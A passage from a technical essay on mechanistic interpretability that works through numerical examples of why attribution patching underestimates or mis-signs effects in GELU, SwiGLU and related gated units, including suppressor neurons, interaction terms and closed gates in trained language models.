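| −1.4 | −0.113 | −0.129 | −0.44 | 2.07 |
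| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.12 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | 0.133 | 0.33 | 2.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

For a GELU unit, the attribution patching estimate is close to zero in two places, the far left tail and the bottom of the dip at about −0.75. Attribution patching misses almost all of the effect at the bottom of the dip because the slope passes through zero there, even though the unit isn't deep in a flat region. Between the two places, the estimate is larger in magnitude. It has the wrong sign for every patch that takes a GELU from below about −0.75 to a positive value, because the slope is negative at the starting point but the output rises.

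Researchers usually rank nodes by absolute value, so a wrong sign on a single prompt pair doesn't by itself lower a node's rank. It can if they average signed scores over many pairs, because positive and negative estimates can cancel. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, partly to avoid this. Their procedure would turn the −0.44 in the table into 0.44, which is still only about a fifth of the true effect.

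### Moving the node past the nonlinear function

Suppose that we patch the post-activation of the example unit instead. The clean value is now −0.004 and the source value 1.954. The metric's slope with respect to the post-activation is 1, so the score is

(1.954 + 0.004) × 1 = 1.96

which is exactly the patching effect. As in the first toy case, the intervention is the same for both nodes, and only the estimate has improved. Attribution patching takes the difference between two values that the model has already computed, and the nonlinear function has already acted on both. We could write the same score as 5 × 0.39, the pre-activation difference times the secant slope.

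This works in all four cases, in both patching directions, and is exact here because everything after the unit is linear. Some error remains in a real model, but Zhang and Wang's measurements in Pythia-410M fit the argument, with a median error of 35.2 per cent for pre-activations and 4.3 per cent for post-activations.

The choice of node removes only the unit's own nonlinear function from the estimate. Suppose that an earlier neuron, with post-activation a, feeds our unit so that

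z = a − 3

and a is 0 on the clean run and 5 on the source run. Patching a moves z from −3 to 2, so the effect is 1.96 again. To get the gradient for a, backpropagation has to pass through the GELU at z = −3, where it picks up the factor −0.012. The score for a is 5 × (−0.012) = −0.06. The earlier neuron is a false negative even though we chose its post-activation as the node.

Kramár and colleagues describe the same problem for connections between components. If a connection ends in a saturated MLP neuron, the small gradient there can lead to a strong underestimate of the connection's effect. For neurons and other nodes that aren't immediately before a nonlinearity, they advise plain attribution patching when averaging over many prompts. This advice deals with the nearest nonlinearity, but most nodes have many more after them. Pythia-410M has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP units each, so a neuron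 in the first layer can influence the output through units in 23 later layers.

One of these later units hides an upstream node only if that node can move the unit's input out of the flat region by itself. If five neurons each contributed 1 to the change in z, patching any one of them would move z only from −3 to −2 and change the GELU's output by −0.04. A score near zero would therefore be about right for each neuron, although patching all five together would change the output by 1.96.

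A unit can also hide the effect of a when it is off on both runs. Suppose a raises z by 5 as before, but another neuron lowers z by 4 on the source run. The unit's pre-activation z is then −3 on the clean run and −2 on the source run. Patching a alone still moves z to 2 and turns the unit on, as in the min(i₁, i₂) example. A list of the units that are off on the clean run and on in the source run would therefore omit this one.

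An upstream node usually affects the output by other routes too, and the gradient sums the contributions from all of them. If a also raises the metric directly by 0.2 per unit, the full effect of patching it is 1.96 + 1 = 2.96, and the score is −0.06 + 1 = 0.94. The score is less than a third of the effect, but it may still be high enough for someone to check the node.

The GELU's negative slope can make this worse. Suppose z is −1.4 on the clean run, patching a raises z by 3.4 to 2, and the direct route adds 0.13 to the metric for every unit of a. The route through the GELU contributes −0.44 to the score, and the direct route contributes +0.44. The score is 0.004, while the actual effect is 2.51. Both routes raise the metric in the model, but the gradient gives the GELU route the wrong sign, so the two contributions nearly cancel in the score.

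## How can both factors of a SwiGLU unit hide its effect?

A GELU unit applies a nonlinear function to one number. In most current language models, each unit instead computes two numbers, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The slope of a product with respect to one factor depends on the size of the other factor, so these units can hide an effect even where the nonlinear function isn't flat.

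### SiLU, SwiGLU and GeGLU

The SiLU, or sigmoid-weighted linear unit, multiplies its input by the sigmoid, σ:

SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

It has the same form as Hendrycks and Gimpel's cruder approximation of GELU, with 1 in place of 1.702. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for networks that learn to play games. In a hard version of Tetris, a small network averaged 214 points with SiLU units and 191 with ReLU units. They give its slope as

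SiLU′(z) = σ(z) × (1 + z(1 − σ(z)))

Like GELU, SiLU dips below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. Its slope ranges from about −0.1 at z ≈ −2.4 to about 1.1 at z ≈ 2.4. The dip is wider than GELU's and fades more slowly to the left. At z = −3, SiLU's slope is still −0.088, while GELU's is −0.012. SiLU's slope doesn't get that small until z is about −6.

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies two projections of its input after passing one of them through a sigmoid. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other functions in place of the sigmoid in a transformer's MLP blocks. The version with SiLU is SwiGLU, after Swish, another name for SiLU, and the version with GELU is GeGLU. For an input vector x, a SwiGLU unit computes

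g = w_g · x (the gate branch)

u = w_u · x (the linear branch)

h = SiLU(g) × u

Here, u now stands for the value of the linear branch and no longer for the output weights. Many papers call this branch the up projection. Since u can be negative, a unit with an open gate can have an output of either sign.

The extra projection needs a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. On held-out text, the log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU, against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.679 for GELU. A bilinear version, which multiplies the two projections without a nonlinearity, reached 1.648, so most of the gain came from the multiplication. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

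Gated units have nevertheless largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU units. *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Google's earlier PaLM also used it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), while the Gemma models use GeGLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). Moonshot AI used SwiGLU in Kimi K2.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026), but the model card for its more recent large model, *Kimi K3*, lists a variant named SiTU-GLU instead.

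### Two slopes, each multiplied by the other branch

By the product rule, the slopes of h are

∂h/∂u = SiLU(g)

∂h/∂g = u × SiLU′(g)

The slope with respect to u is near zero when g is far below zero or close to zero, because SiLU(g) is near zero in both cases. The slope with respect to g is near zero when u is near zero or when SiLU is flat, either in its left tail or at the bottom of its dip.

The next table shows how this affects the first-order estimate. The source run always has g = 3 and u = 2, and the estimate for each branch is its slope on the clean run times its change.

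| Clean g | Clean u | Estimate from g | Estimate from u | Sum | True change in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.43 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 5.57 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.72 |
| −6 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 5.72 |

A small u doesn't distort the estimate if the gate is already at its source value, because only u changes and the unit is linear in u. If the gate still has to open further, as in the second row, the estimate can be less than a third of the true change even though the gate is open in both runs. When the gate is closed at −6, the estimate fails unless u is very large, and a small u makes the slope with respect to g even smaller.

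The gate isn't saturated in the row that starts at (0, 0), since SiLU has a slope of ½ at zero. Both slopes of h are zero because the slope through each factor is proportional to the other factor, and both factors are zero. The same thing happens in Shazeer's bilinear unit, which has no flat region. Going from (0, 0) to (3, 2) raises g × u by 6, but the estimate is 0. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) describes a related effect on training. A gated block needs two projected signals to occur together, so the product weakens a feature until both branches have learned to respond to it.

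A researcher can't identify units with hidden effects just by looking for small values of u on the source run, because the scale of u is arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying the linear branch's weights by a constant and dividing the unit's output weights by the same constant changes the gradients of those weights but not the model's function. With a constant of 10, a rise in u from 0.1 to 2 between the runs becomes a rise from 1 to 20, which is still twentyfold. The slope with respect to u shrinks tenfold while the change in u grows tenfold, so the attribution score stays the same.

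### The example in full

We work through the last row of the table, assuming, as with the GELU unit, that the metric rises by 1 whenever h rises by 1.

- **Output on the clean run:** SiLU(−6) = −6 × 0.00247 = −0.0148, and −0.0148 × 0.1 = −0.0015
- **Output on the source run:** SiLU(3) = 3 × 0.9526 = 2.8577, and 2.8577 × 2 = 5.7154
- **True change:** 5.7154 + 0.0015 = 5.717
- **Slope with respect to g:** SiLU′(−6) = 0.00247 × (1 − 6 × 0.9975) = −0.0123, and −0.0123 × 0.1 = −0.00123
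- **Slope with respect to u:** SiLU(−6) = −0.0148
- **Summed estimate:** 9 × (−0.00123) + 1.9 × (−0.0148) = −0.011 − 0.028 = −0.039

The metric rises by 5.72, but the estimate is a fall of 0.04. Other gates give similar results for the same four numbers:

| Unit | Function on the gate branch | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid | 0.007 | 1.90 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | 0 | 6 |
| GeGLU | GELU | −0.00000004 | 5.99 |
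| SwiGLU | SiLU | −0.04 | 5.72 |

Patching g alone in the SwiGLU unit opens the gate but leaves u at 0.1, so h changes by (2.8577 + 0.0148) × 0.1 = 0.29. Patching u alone leaves the gate closed, so h changes by −0.0148 × 1.9 = −0.03. These effects add up to 0.26, less than a twentieth of the change in h when g and u are patched together.

### The interaction term

To find the rest, write S for SiLU(g), and let Δ mark the difference between the source run and the clean run. The clean output is S × u and the source output is (S + ΔS)(u + Δu). Expanding the second and subtracting the first gives

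Δh = ΔS × u + S × Δu + ΔS × Δu

The terms on the right are the effect of patching g alone, the effect of patching u alone, and an interaction term that is present only if both branches change. In the example they are

0.287 − 0.028 + 5.458 = 5.717

so the interaction accounts for 95 per cent of the change.

The estimate for u alone is exact. With g fixed, h is linear in u with slope SiLU(g), so the slope times Δu gives the whole effect however far u moves. The score is only −0.03 because raising u while the gate is closed barely changes h. The score for g alone is −0.01, but the true effect is 0.29. That error is small compared with 5.72, and correcting it would only bring the sum of the two scores to 0.26. More accurate scores for the separate branches can't recover the joint effect, because each score holds the other branch at its clean value and so omits the interaction term.

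Patching the branches one after the other accounts for the whole effect, but the credit each branch gets depends on the order. Patching the gate g first gives it 0.29 and u 5.43. Patching u first gives it −0.03 and g 5.75. The branch patched last gets nearly all the credit, and the unit's structure gives no reason to prefer either order.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method has no source run and divides up the unit's output on a single run. It scores each branch with the other frozen. Either branch would then receive the whole output, so the method weights the two scores by fractions that add up to 1. The default is half each, a common rule for products. They also varied the weights for the linear branches and attention values together. Scores for input tokens were most accurate when these pathways had 50 to 70 per cent of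 the weight, but scores for internal components were most accurate at about 20 per cent. They acknowledge that discarding the second-order cross-derivatives may make the method less accurate for strongly coupled components.

In the opposite direction, the separate effects sum to more than the joint effect. Take (g, u) = (3, 2) as the clean run and (−6, 0.1) as the source run. Patching g alone lowers h by 5.75 and patching u alone lowers it by 5.43, while patching both lowers it by 5.72. Either branch can switch the unit off, so the interaction term is now +5.46 and cancels the double counting. The unit is an example of the component Heimersheim and Nanda describe, which is active only if both its inputs are. The first-order estimates are −19.59 for g and −5.43 for u, and their sum is about 4.4 times the joint effect.

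### Earlier nodes that move both branches

Researchers rarely treat g and u as separate nodes. *Weight Patching* (2026), for instance, treats a SwiGLU neuron as a single unit with an activation produced jointly by the gate and up projections. If the node is h, the score in the example is exact, as it was for the GELU unit's post-activation.

The interaction term does affect the nodes before the unit. Both branches read the same residual-stream vector, so an earlier neuron or attention head will often change both at once. Leaving aside the rescaling step before the block, the gradient of h with respect to x is

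u × SiLU′(g) × w_g + SiLU(g) × w_u

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) derives the same two terms for a whole gated MLP, including the rescaling. In the example, the gradient is −0.0012 × w_g − 0.0148 × w_u, so the unit passes on little of any upstream change.

Suppose an earlier neuron with post-activation a feeds both branches, so that

g = −6 + 9a

u = 0.1 + 1.9a

and a is 0 on the clean run and 1 on the source run. Patching a is a single replacement, and its effect is 5.72. Its score is −0.04, so it is a false negative. As a rises from 0 to 1, h first falls to about −0.31, a little over halfway, and doesn't climb back to zero until a reaches two thirds. Nearly all of the effect comes from the last third of the change, far from the point where attribution patching takes the slope.

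If two different neurons feed the branches, their low scores are not false negatives. The neuron that moves only the gate has an effect of 0.29, and the one that moves only the linear branch has an effect of −0.03. The remaining 5.46 appears only when a researcher patches both neurons. The low scores of the five neurons that fed the GELU unit were not false negatives either.

Zhang and Wang describe this case in terms of second derivatives. A joint patch adds a cross term for every pair of components, so the number of terms grows with the square of the number of components. They point out that these terms don't affect the ranking of components patched one at a time. Even the cross term would help little here if computed on the clean run, because the closed gate makes the local interaction look as negligible as the local slopes. The mixed second derivative of h is SiLU′(g), so the estimated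 cross term is 9 × 1.9 × (−0.0123) = −0.21, while the true interaction is 5.46.

### Does the linear branch keep a path open for gradients?

Gated linear units might seem to be protected against this problem, because Dauphin and colleagues designed them to help gradients through deep networks. Their comparison was with an earlier gated tanh unit, or GTU:

GLU: h = u × σ(g)

GTU: h = tanh(u) × σ(g)

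In the GTU, the gradient to u includes the factor tanh′(u), which shrinks it at every layer. The GLU applies no nonlinear function to u, so only the gate, σ(g), multiplies the gradient to u. Dauphin and colleagues compare this path to a multiplicative skip connection.

Their experiments support the argument as it applies to training. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, GLU networks learned faster and reached a lower perplexity than networks with GTU, tanh or ReLU units. On a larger set of news text, the GLU network's perplexity was about 5 points lower than the ReLU network's after 100 hours of training. The ReLU network also learned quickly, which Dauphin and colleagues explain by the linear path through its active units.

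The claim of an unscaled path covers only "activated gating units". Even without the tanh, the gradient to u is still multiplied by the gate. At g = −6 the sigmoid is 0.0025, so the linear path passes on about 1/400 of the gradient.

As g falls, the gradient to u reaches zero sooner in a SwiGLU unit than in a unit with a sigmoid gate. At g = 0, a sigmoid gate still passes half the gradient, but SiLU(0) = 0, so a SwiGLU gate passes none. Below zero, the SiLU factor is negative. Dam and Gopalakrishnan describe this as a leak, in which a closed gate passes on a small negative multiple of the linear branch's output. An open SwiGLU gate can amplify the gradient, by a factor of 2.86 at g = 3.

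A linear path that works well in training can therefore still fail in attribution. Training requires enough gradient to reach the earlier layers across many units and tokens. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most gates are closed at any one token, but the open units can carry that gradient, and the residual stream also carries gradient around the block. Gradient through these other routes does not add the missing 5.72 to the score of a neuron that would open one particular closed unit.

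Attention blocks can have gates too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model that multiplies its attention output by a softplus gate, which is always positive and has no upper limit. The gate starts training near 1, whereas a sigmoid gate would start at ½. The gradient to the attention output is still multiplied by the gate's value, so it nearly vanishes when the gate is close to zero, as it does in a SwiGLU unit.

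Kimi K3's SiTU unit makes the linear branch nonlinear again. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula as

h = [4 tanh(g/4) × σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)]

In a SiTU unit, the first factor resembles SiLU but can't exceed 4, and the second stays between −25 and 25. For the patch from (−6, 0.1) to (3, 2), the estimate is −0.02 and the true change is 4.83, so the closed gate hides the effect as before. The caps also make both factors nearly flat at large positive inputs. The slope of the second factor is only 0.07 at u = 50, and the slope of the first is about 0.01 at g = 12. If a patch lowers g from 12 to 0 and leaves u unchanged, the first factor falls from 3.98 to 0, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.12. Switching off a gate this far open can therefore also produce a false negative in a SiTU unit, whereas the estimate for a SwiGLU unit would overstate the effect slightly, if at all.

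## Why can a component that switches a unit off look unimportant?

In most of the examples so far, a patch switched a unit on by adding something to its input. A patch can also switch a unit on by removing a suppressor, which here means an earlier neuron or attention head that keeps the unit off. Attribution patching can miss the effect of removing a suppressor because the gradient still has to pass through the unit that is off.

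### One suppressor

Take a ReLU unit with two inputs, an exciter e and a suppressor s:

z = 2e − 5s

h = max(0, z)

As before, the metric rises by 1 whenever h rises by 1. On the clean run e = s = 1, so z = −3 and h = 0. On the source run s = 0, and patching in that value raises both z and h to 2, so the patching effect is 2. The slope of h with respect to s on the clean run is −5 × ReLU′(−3) = −5 × 0 = 0, so the score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0 and the suppressor is a false negative.

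The exciter also gets a score of zero, which is correct because removing e lowers z from −3 to −5 and the unit stays off. The gradient gives the exciter and the other input the same score, although the other input is the only reason the unit is off.

### Partial and complete suppression

We can see when the gradient stops working by replacing the suppressor's weight of 5 with a variable w. With e = s = 1, the pre-activation is 2 − w. The table gives the score and the true effect of removing s for a ReLU and a GELU.

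| Weight w | Clean z | ReLU score | ReLU effect | GELU score | GELU effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 2.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.25 | 2.11 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 | −0.06 | 1.96 |

For a ReLU, the score is exact as long as the suppressor only weakens the unit. A suppressor that cuts the unit's output by 95 per cent scores 1.9, but one that cuts it to zero scores 0. A ranking by score would therefore put the weaker suppressor near the top and the stronger one at the bottom. For a GELU, the score changes gradually. It peaks at about 1.3 when w is 1.5, then falls, and turns negative when w passes 2.75.

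In a SwiGLU unit, the accuracy of the suppressor's score also depends on which branch it acts on. If it brings the linear branch to zero but leaves the gate open, its score is exact, even though the unit's output is zero. If it closes the gate, attribution patching misses its effect, as in the earlier patch from g = −6 to 3 with u at 2.

Gradient-based methods do find some inhibitory neurons. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that traces and labels circuits automatically. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the pipeline found a cluster of neurons that it labelled as inhibiting southern capitals. Setting the cluster to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 98.4 per cent. On a prompt that sometimes produces harmful medical advice, zeroing a separate 13-neuron cluster raised the rate of harmful answers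 from 28 to 88 per cent.

Neurons like these, which lower a logit directly, can get sizeable scores because no ReLU or other gate follows the logits to block the gradient. But the pipeline keeps only neurons whose activation multiplied by gradient exceeds a threshold, so we can't infer from the neurons it keeps how many suppressors it missed because they had shut a unit off completely.

### Two suppressors

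Now add a second suppressor of the same strength:

z = 2e − 5s₁ − 5s₂

With all three inputs at 1, z = −8. Removing either suppressor alone raises z only to −3, so the unit stays off. As in DeepLIFT's two-input network, each suppressor's attribution score and patching effect are both zero, so neither is a false negative. Their effect appears only when both are patched together, which raises z and the output to 2.

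Weaker suppressors can produce false negatives here. If two suppressors each have a weight of 1.5, z is −1 on the clean run. Removing either one raises z to 0.5, so each has an effect of 0.5 but a score of 0. Removing both has an effect of 2.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of redundancy an OR gate, because any one of several inputs is enough. The paper compares what different search methods find when they start from a run with all inputs present. When a greedy search removes s₁, the output doesn't change, so the search leaves s₁ out. When it then removes s₂, the output jumps, so it keeps s₂. It finds only one of the two suppressors, and which one depends on the search order. A gradient-based search computes every slope with both suppressors present, so it finds neither.

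Starting from the opposite run, with e = 1 and both suppressors absent, solves this, as it did in DeepLIFT's network. Adding either suppressor then switches the unit off, and each gets a score of −5.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small. In one task, the prompt described a shopping trip by Mary and John, and the model had to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. They searched for important connections in both patching directions and classed those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates. Removing one such connection changed the output little. Removing circuits built from both directions damaged performance more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone, and the difference was greatest for the gradient-based method. This is good evidence that a one-directional search misses redundant components. But the evidence isn't specific to suppressors,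 because the OR gates mostly joined components that did the same job, such as backup heads.

### Inactive features in attribution graphs

Circuit tracing has a related limitation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) study Anthropic's models by replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder, a wide network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs while using few of its units at a time. These units are called features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how the features influence one another and the output. By default it includes only active features, about a hundred per token position, so it leaves out any feature that another component has switched off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

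Ameisen and colleagues list the absence of inactive features from their default graph as a limitation, because a feature's inactivity may be key to explaining a response. Their example is a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that represent known people or questions with known answers suppress this group. To explain why the model makes something up instead of admitting ignorance, a researcher has to find out what kept the "can't answer" features off.

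A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph. The edges leading to it then show the suppressors, because each edge measures a contribution to the feature's pre-activation, which the ReLU's zero slope doesn't affect. In the example with one suppressor, e would have an edge of +2 and s an edge of −5, which add up to z = −3.

The hard part is choosing which of the millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt of a pair. They expect such pairs to be important for much future work. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which removing a single feature would switch on. This search would find the unit with one suppressor of weight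 5, but not the unit with two suppressors, which is two ablations away.

The problem remains when researchers look at connections across many prompts. Most connections in a transcoder are too weak or incidental to matter, so researchers need a filter. One candidate is TWERA, a measure that gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together (*Circuit Insights*, 2025). But a strong suppressor and its target are rarely active together, because the suppressor switches the target off. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filters based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory connections for this reason.

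Recording only post-activations hides suppression as well. In the example, when the suppressor is active, h is 0 whether e is 1 or 0. The pre-activation still carries information about e, since it is −3 when e is 1 and −5 when e is 0. Adding 4 to the bias would make that information visible, because h would then equal e. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports the same effect in small trained networks, where a ReLU clipped a useful signal and a shift in the bias exposed it.

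### How often does attribution miss suppressors?

No study seems to have measured how many suppressors attribution patching misses in a language model. Measuring this would require removing many components one at a time, picking out those whose removal switches on a unit that was off, and comparing the effect of each removal with the component's attribution score. The closest work is on image models.

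Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images from text. They attributed to pre-activations, as Ameisen and colleagues do, and found a feature that was active on the word "dog" and had negative edges to features for cats. They then intervened on 36 generations from dog prompts:

- **Suppressor alone:** multiplying its activation by −60, which reverses its influence, never produced a cat.
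- **Dog features alone:** multiplying their activations by −60 removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one.
- **Both together:** multiplying the suppressor by −30 and the dog features by −20 produced a cat in 13 images.

The suppressor alone therefore had no effect on whether a cat appeared. A score of zero would have been correct, and no single replacement would have revealed its role. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't clean, because the joint experiment used different strengths from the other two. They also chose the feature after browsing many graphs, so the result doesn't show how common such suppressors are.

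Inhibition appears to be common in image classifiers. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier, and pasted a small patch chosen to inhibit that channel into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with the inhibiting patch and to 2.68 with a random one. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03 with the inhibiting patch and to 0.16 with a random one. These experiments show that suppressors exist, but Hesse and colleagues didn't test whether gradients miss them when a unit is fully off, and they leave language models to future work.

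They also found a case in which overlooking inhibition led to misclassifications. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. To stop the network from relying on the patch, they penalised any attribution from the patch to the "benign" output. But the network could still use the patch as evidence against "malignant". When they added patches to malignant images, it classified only 17 per cent of them correctly. Penalising the patch's attribution to the "malignant" output as well raised this to 43 per cent.

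### What to patch instead

Setting the suppressed unit to zero tells a researcher nothing, because its output is already zero. Patching in the unit's value from a run where it is on shows that the unit can affect the output, but not what kept it off. To find that out, the researcher has to patch the suppressor itself, on a prompt where the unit would otherwise be on. In the example this means a prompt with e = 1:

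| e on the clean run | s on the clean run | Patch | Change in z | AtP score | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | remove s | −3 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | add s | 2 to −3 | −5 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | remove s | −5 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the exciter has to be present. Without it, the unit stays off whatever happens to the suppressor, so even a real patch has no effect.

If the suppressor is active on the clean run, the researcher has to remove it and rerun the model, because the gradient won't reveal it. The diagnostics discussed later address how to choose candidates without trying every component. If the suppressor is absent from the clean run, attribution patching can find it. The score of −5 overstates its effect, but the suppressor will rank high enough to be verified, which will correct the score. For the "can't answer" features, the researcher would take the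 gradient on the Batkin prompt, where they are active, and patch in values from the Jordan prompt.

Hesse and colleagues address this problem in image classifiers by computing attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the features that inhibit it are present. Their method can use the gradient on these images because a class output, such as a logit, has no ReLU after it. For a hidden unit that is completely off, they would need to attribute to its pre-activation.

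Adding the suppressor works only if the score uses the difference between two runs. Some methods instead multiply the node's activation by the gradient, which amounts to comparing the activation with zero. Arora and colleagues do this, with a modified gradient, when they have no paired prompts. In the example, the suppressor's score is 1 × 0 = 0 when s is active and 0 × (−5) = 0 when s is absent, even though adding or removing the suppressor changes the output by 2.

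## How often are gates closed in trained models, and what do closed gates contribute?

Suppression is one reason a unit can be off, but in trained language models most units are off most of the time. On an ordinary pair of prompts, false negatives come mainly from units that switch on between the clean run and the source run. Being off isn't enough to produce one, so a count of inactive units is useful mostly for what it implies about switching.

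### ReLU units that rarely or never turn on

In a ReLU model, a unit is off exactly when its post-activation is zero. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that only 3.0 per cent of post-activations were non-zero in T5-Base, an early Google language model. At the start of training the share was about 50 per cent, as expected with random weights. In the first layer of the trained model, every unit turned on for at least a few of the 409,600 test tokens, but about 93.5 per cent were on for less than a tenth of the tokens.

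If 3 per cent of units are on in the source run, at most 3 per cent can go from off to on between the runs, or about 90 of the 3,072 units in an average T5-Base layer at any one position. This limit doesn't cover units that are off in both runs but would turn on if a researcher patched a single earlier node.

Other ReLU models have many dead units. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran Meta's OPT models on over 20 million tokens and called a neuron dead if it never turned on. In some layers of the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70 per cent of neurons were dead. The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. A dead neuron might respond to some pattern too rare to appear in the sample, but it is unlikely to turn on in any given prompt pair.

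*Stochastic activations* (2025) reports a possible cause of permanent inactivity. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large fraction of the MLP units had input weights less than a thousandth of the average size. Hardly any input could activate such a unit enough to matter.

Even a live neuron may be unable to change state between two particular prompts. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that detect specific tokens, such as the variants of "weather", whatever the preceding text. Between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, a token detector can change state only where the tokens differ, which excludes the final "in". Other OPT neurons turn on only in certain ranges of token positions, so they are in the same state in two prompts of equal length.

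Some newer models use a squared ReLU, which is also exactly flat below zero. *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average of 92.7 per cent zeros in Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training. Both figures count dead units together with units that switch on for some inputs.

### Three meanings of "off" in gated models

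Counting zeros doesn't show how often SwiGLU gates are closed, because SiLU is small but not zero for negative inputs. *Stochastic activations* labels SiLU "not sparse" for comparison with other activations. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports on squared-ReLU and SwiGLU units in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Most of the squared-ReLU outputs were zero, but only about one in 85 million values in the SwiGLU branch was.

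Dam and Gopalakrishnan counted closed gates, which depend only on the sign of the pre-activation. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead tested how many values a model can do without. At each token, they kept the largest values in a vector and set the rest to zero, in every layer at once. They then looked for the largest share of zeros at which the model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy, averaged over nine tasks.

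| What counts as off | Where | Share off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is exactly zero | Squared-ReLU units, mixture-of-experts model | 85.7% | *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* |
| Output is exactly zero | SwiGLU branch | 0.000001% | *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* |
| Gate pre-activation is zero or negative | Gates in ten SwiGLU and GeGLU models | 62–83% | Dam and Gopalakrishnan |
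| Model can do without the value | Gate outputs, Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Model can do without the value | Whole units, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Model can do without the value | Gate outputs, Gemma 3 27B | 53% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Model can do without the value | Whole units, Gemma 3 27B | 74% | Szatkowski and colleagues |

The shares in the last four rows are mostly lower than the share of closed gates, partly because a closed gate can have a larger output in magnitude than an open one. SiLU is −0.28 at −1.28 but only 0.17 at 0.3, so a rule that selects by magnitude may keep the closed gate and drop the open one. The gate is also not especially sparse. In Llama 3.1 8B, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 31 per cent of the linear branch's values, slightly more than they could remove from the gate. Larger models generally tolerated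 having more values set to zero.

None of these definitions identifies saturated units, since a closed gate whose input is near zero still has a sizeable slope. To predict false negatives, we would want to count the gates that have a slope near zero on the clean run and then open in the source run, which none of these studies does.

The sign-based figures do set an upper limit on how many gates can have opened since the clean run. If 17 to 38 per cent of gates are open in the source run, at most that share can have opened, or about 2,400 to 5,400 gates in a layer of 14,336 units. This is a much larger share than in T5-Base.

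Most of these gates probably open only a little. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* examined two very small SwiGLU models, with 9 million and 30 million parameters. Only 2.7 and 5.0 per cent of their gate pre-activations were above 0.88, but the units with these wide-open gates accounted for 49 and 55 per cent of the total squared output. If larger models are similar, a few units have large outputs at any one token, and switching those units would matter most.

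### Small negative outputs that add up

A closed SwiGLU gate still outputs a small negative value, which reverses the neuron's usual effect. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B that normally makes the word "again" less likely when its gate is open. On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

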